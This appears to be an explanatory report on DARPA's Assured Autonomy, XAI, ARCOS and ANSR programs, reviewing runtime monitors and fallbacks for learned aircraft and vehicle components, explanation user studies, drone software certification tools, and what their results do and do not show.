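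A tool that moved between programs would be better evidence than any of this. The nearest example is Copilot, a programming language for runtime monitors that Galois created with NASA and chose for its Assured Autonomy project. Galois planned for the system to recalculate its level of assurance when a monitor detects that a design assumption has failed, then warn the user or change its behavior. But Copilot did not come from another of the four programs, and GE's description of Galois' part in ARCOS does not mention it.

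The ARCOS portal makes it easier to reuse tools across programs by offering simulators, verification tools and software for building assurance cases. An ANSR team could use an ARCOS tool without sharing a contractor or manager with that program. The team's code and experiments would show this reuse, but budgets and contract notices would not, because they list who received money and how much.

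## What demonstrations and experiments found

After 18 months of work, Assured Autonomy's researchers ended the program's first phase by trying their tools on a small aircraft, an off-road military vehicle and an undersea vehicle. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports success on all three but gives almost no figures.

### The air, land and underwater trials

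Boeing supplied a simulator and the test aircraft. UC Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT Inc. supplied the assurance tools. The aircraft had to taxi along an airfield, follow the centerline and avoid obstacles. In the live test, it detected an obstacle and steered around it. When its camera feed became noisy or obscured, it stopped until it could safely continue.

HRL Laboratories worked with the Army on the land vehicle. HRL researchers first calculated the circumstances in which a learned component might misbehave, then ran those cases in simulation to confirm that they were unsafe. On the vehicle, a learned component classified laser measurements as ground or not ground so the vehicle could find obstacles in its path. DARPA reported a significant improvement over a baseline but did not say how large it was.

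Vanderbilt, the University of Pennsylvania and Northrop Grumman had an undersea vehicle inspect a structure on the seafloor without a map. The vehicle used much less time and energy than usual and did in one mission what would typically take several. This is the only one of the three trials for which DARPA reported a mission benefit. That benefit came from the learned component, so it gives operators a reason to want one but doesn't show how well the assurance tools worked.

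DARPA did not report the number of runs, false alarms or missed hazards. Without the number of runs, nobody can put an upper limit on the failure rate, even if no run failed. Neema said the technology still needed important work before real-world use, including better coverage of hazards and more robustness to changes in the environment.

Vanderbilt, Berkeley and Collins, which took part in the trials, later became three of the four teams working on assurance in ANSR. Researchers kept using the undersea vehicle as an example. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) includes it as a case study in combining safety arguments, runtime monitoring and verification of learned components.

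### An aircraft that taxis by camera

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes Collins's part of the aircraft work in enough detail to follow each step.

The learned component was a neural network that used camera images to estimate how far the aircraft was from the centerline, and the steering relied on this estimate. To create a fault, the engineers trained one version of the network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m. They trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon.

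Three monitors estimated the same distance by other means. The preferred one added up the aircraft's movements from GPS velocity readings. Another found the painted line with conventional image processing. The third added up readings from acceleration sensors and served as a backup when the other two were unavailable. The system used whichever monitor's estimate had the highest confidence. A separate monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data, which helped determine when the system could switch back to the network.

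The fallback had two levels, slow and halt. The system chose between them by predicting how far from the centerline the aircraft would be when it stopped. Slowing down helps because braking distance is

d = v² ÷ 2a,

where *v* is speed and *a* is deceleration. Suppose the aircraft taxis at 10 meters per second and can brake at 2 meters per second squared. It needs 25 meters to stop, but only 6.25 meters at half the speed. If it is pointing 5 degrees away from the centerline, it will drift about 2.2 meters sideways while stopping from the higher speed and about 0.5 meters from the lower one. A slow aircraft can therefore get closer to the edge before it has to halt. Slowing also gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to become more certain.

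The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe with both badly trained networks. Collins Aerospace published videos of the aircraft with and without the monitors. These results are good evidence that the design can work, but the engineers chose the faults themselves. Cofer did not report how often the aircraft left the taxiway or stopped unnecessarily, so the effect on safety and task completion remains unmeasured.

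Cofer also asked whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They could here because GPS and a painted line provide other ways to find the centerline. But ANSR's drone has to decide whether someone is hostile, which no simple sensor can check.

In another paper from the program, *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) calculated confidence in a neural network's safety properties while an aviation platform was operating, so that the crew observing for safety could see how much assurance the system had at that moment. The calculations formed part of a dynamic assurance case, so this central idea of the program was used in a working system.

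### The cost of falling back

In September 2020, Cofer listed reducing unnecessary runway stops as a goal, nearly two years before DARPA used the ANSR call to criticize frequent fallbacks. Engineers in Assured Autonomy had therefore already seen the problem, although Cofer's account doesn't show how serious it was.

Some false alarms come from the way monitors guarantee safety. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a one-tenth-scale race car whose steering controllers include a neural network. A monitor calculates where the car could be over the next second and switches to a safer controller if any of those positions overlaps an obstacle. To include every possible position, the monitor encloses them in boxes that are slightly too large, so a box may touch a wall that the car would have missed.

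The monitor can make the boxes tighter by using smaller time steps, but each round of calculation takes about twice as long as the last, and the monitor has only 25 milliseconds. If the first round took 2 milliseconds, the first three would take 14 and a fourth would bring the total to 30, so the monitor would have to stop after three, and some false alarms would remain. A better neural network would not remove this limit, although it might steer the car close to walls less often.

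*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) measured how switching between a trained controller and a more cautious backup affected a wheeled robot's speed. On one path the backup never took over, and the robot averaged 0.543 meters per second, almost the same as with the trained controller alone. On a square path the backup took over, and the robot's average speed fell, partly because a waiting period kept the backup in control for 12.45 seconds after a switch. At its average speed on the first path, the robot could have covered nearly 7 meters in that time.

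These results support ANSR's complaint that fallbacks hurt performance, but only partly support DARPA's explanation that learned components are brittle. Some of the performance loss here came from cautious calculations and the rules for switching back. Engineers can reduce that part of the loss without changing how the network learns, as Cofer tried to do with the slow setting.

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), which DARPA partly funded, addresses the further difficulty of combining many monitors when a safety proof depends on several assumptions. The researchers used an undersea vehicle simulator that Northrop Grumman had helped develop.

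Combining confidence from several monitors is hard because the guaranteed minimum falls as assumptions are added. If one monitor gives 95% confidence in its assumption and another gives 90%, the chance that both assumptions hold is at least 85%, however they are related. With ten assumptions at 95% each, the guaranteed minimum is only 50%. Neema's target for the third phase was 1,000 items of conditional evidence. If a single claim depended on all of them, the guaranteed minimum would be zero even with 99.9% confidence in each. Engineers would need to know how the assumptions were related, or build the argument so that each claim depended on only a few.

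### A fault found in a collision-avoidance network

In the second phase, Collins worked on keeping an aircraft a safe distance from other traffic. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes demonstrations of this kind with two aircraft. A neural network proposed a way around the other aircraft, and a conventional planner proposed an alternative. A monitor predicted both aircraft's paths, checked the separation and selected a plan. The demonstrations included various angles of approach, a moving storm and a deliberately defective network.

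Cong Liu, Cofer and Denis Osipychev also analyzed Boeing's collision-avoidance network with Marabou, a tool that checks a neural network's behavior mathematically. When both aircraft were flying in the same direction less than 2,750 meters apart, the network always turned away, as it should. But it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance analyzed.

This is some of the best evidence that Assured Autonomy's general approach could find a serious fault before flight. It also supports the other complaint in the ANSR call, that finding a fault is easier than fixing one. Cofer reported the fault but no repair, and still listed how to improve the network's training as a question. A backup planner might prevent a collision without removing the fault from the network.

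In the same talk, Cofer presented Collins's project for ANSR. The company planned to use contracts between components, runtime monitoring and a dynamic assurance case. A contract states what a component guarantees as long as its inputs meet certain assumptions. Collins had used contracts, monitors and assurance cases in Assured Autonomy and proposed to apply them to neuro-symbolic AI. This reuse of methods is clearer evidence of a link between the programs than a shared contractor alone. However, Cofer was describing a plan in May 2023 and did not yet have results from ANSR.

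### When explanations helped people

*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reviews what succeeded and failed in XAI. Matt Turek, a co-author, reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that about 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies. Around 10,800 worked through an experiment on their own, many of them through online services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video.

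People preferred AI systems that explained their decisions, but the explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need the help. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, and especially useful in unusual cases. The effort of interpreting them could also make people perform worse.

An explanation can be useful and harmful at once. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 decisions right. If explanations help a user correct five of the ten errors, the number of correct decisions rises to 95. But if they also lead the user to reject six correct decisions, it falls to 89, which is worse than accepting every decision. The user would need explanations that help tell errors from correct decisions.

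Rutgers University and GE Healthcare tested explanations on radiologists looking for a collapsed lung. The system explained its decisions by showing similar images from its training data. The radiologists became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. This was a success by XAI's standards because the radiologists understood the system, but it does not show that they made better diagnoses.

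The 12,700 participants came from experiments with different tasks, systems and measures, so they cannot be treated as one trial. Turek gave general findings but no overall estimate of how much explanations improved performance.

Although XAI was mainly meant for end users, some of its research produced explanations that helped inspectors look for faults, which was closer to the concerns of the assurance programs. Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for finding backdoors, hidden triggers that make an image classifier give a wrong answer. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the automated detection systems alone.

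Berkeley's work came closer to ANSR. Its researchers used a method developed for explanations to check whether a classifier relied on the right parts of an image. This raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on images of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on images of aircraft. They also found that written advice from people could make a self-driving system safer by supplying knowledge missing from its training. This advice increased trust more than explanations alone did.

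The advice research is similar to ANSR's idea of adding readable knowledge to a neural network. Berkeley worked on XAI, Assured Autonomy and ANSR, so the idea could have reached ANSR through Berkeley. But Turek's summary does not connect the advice research to ANSR, and other researchers had long been combining rules with learning.

### ARCOS and a drone's emergency software

For ARCOS, Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues from SRI, Honeywell and the University of Washington tested tools on the emergency module of a small drone (*DesCert*, 2022). The module, which is conventional software rather than a neural network, handles a low battery, loss of GPS, loss of radio contact and flight outside the permitted area. SRI also worked on XAI and ANSR.

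The researchers began by turning a general description of the module into precise requirements. They found that the description did not say what the drone should do if its battery ran low and GPS also failed. A drone with a low battery was supposed to return to its launch point, but it could not do so without GPS. The researchers added a rule that the drone should land immediately in that case.

The team then used automated tools to check the requirements. One proved, for example, that the drone could not remain in normal flight once the battery fell below a certain level. Another generated tests just above and below important limits, such as battery readings of 19.99 and 20.01 around a limit of 20. They loaded the evidence into RACK, a database GE was developing to organize evidence for certifiers.

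The tools also produced warnings that a person had to interpret. One warned that the battery rules did not specify what the drone should do when its battery was good and its GPS was working. That was true, but another part of the requirements contained the rules for normal flight. The researchers had checked each part separately and planned to improve how the tools combined the parts. Until then, an official might have to spend time dismissing similar warnings.

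The exercise shows that the tools could produce useful evidence, but not that they save time or money. Researchers could test this by giving the same software change to two groups of certifiers, one with the tools and one without, and comparing their time, spending and mistakes.

GE's figure of one year and $5 million for recertifying a modest change is its own estimate of existing practice, not a result from ARCOS. Nextgov's *Software Certification Could Get A Little Simpler Under Evolving DARPA Project* (2022) quotes GE engineer Kit Siu on a best case in which engineers propose a change in the morning and get approval to fly by lunchtime. Because that best case is a hope, the difference between it and GE's estimate should not be counted as a saving.

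By June 2024, DARPA official Benjamin Bishop thought the technology was viable but was still asking whether the Defense Department could adopt it widely. Judson reported that Bishop told a conference the tools also had to work for people without PhDs. Bishop said large technology companies were already using some of the tools, but gave no measurements.

The drone exercise has more in common with Assured Autonomy than ARCOS's documents indicate. Collins's aircraft depended on conventional software to slow or stop it when the neural network failed. The drone's emergency module does a similar job, and its conflict between GPS and the battery shows that a fallback can also fail. ARCOS's tools could help check this kind of software even when they cannot check the network it backs up.

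The network itself would need different evidence. Shankar and colleagues organized their evidence around DO-178C, an aviation software standard that includes tracing code to requirements and measuring how much of the code the tests exercise. Cofer argued that neither approach works for neural networks, because nobody can trace an individual network setting to a requirement, and tests can easily exercise the whole network without revealing unintended behavior.

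### ANSR near the end of its schedule

DARPA planned for ANSR to last 48 months from January 2023. If it is on schedule, the program is now near the end of its last phase, when DARPA planned to hold the live reconnaissance exercise.

DARPA's 2023 announcement of the teams and SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* describe what the researchers intended to build. Neither includes test scores, so they do not show whether the approach worked.

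Related research gives some reason for caution. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) compares neural networks that feed into explicit rules with systems that also use neural networks for the reasoning. The tasks included classifying images, reasoning about several images and recognizing speech. On many of them, using more reasoning steps in Scallop, the study's neuro-symbolic tool, had little or no effect on measures of assurance. The study is relevant whether or not ANSR funded it, but it tested one tool and none of ANSR's missions.

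One possible reason is that correct rules can be applied to incorrect inputs. Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits and a rule adds them. If the network reads each digit correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it reads both correctly about 98% of the time. If poor images reduce its accuracy on each digit to 90%, it reads both correctly only 81% of the time. The addition rule is correct in both cases, but it cannot detect a misread digit.

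Rules can help more when they check one observation against another, as the rule about how far a truck can move between two images does. An ANSR experiment would therefore need to show which rules helped and under what conditions.

ANSR's target of less than a 5% fall in performance would also need a comparison with a purely neural system. Suppose a hybrid system's accuracy falls from 60% to 58% when the scene changes, while a neural system's falls from 95% to 88%. Only the hybrid would meet the target, but the neural system would still be far more accurate. Evaluators should report accuracy before and after the change, completed missions and safety failures, with both systems using similar data and hardware.

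### Why the results cannot rank the programs

XAI's experiments measured how people responded to explanations. Assured Autonomy's trials tested how machines behaved when something went wrong, and the ARCOS exercise tested whether tools could produce evidence about software. XAI's experiments had by far the most participants, but a larger user study would not show whether an aircraft stays on a taxiway, and a successful taxi test would not show that a certifier can review the aircraft's software more quickly.

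The programs could be compared more directly if researchers applied their methods to the same drone and measured whether operators understood it, how often it failed, how often it completed its mission and how long certification took. The best method would still depend on the problem. An operator who trusts the drone too much may need a better explanation, while a drone that keeps stopping needs better perception or a less cautious fallback.
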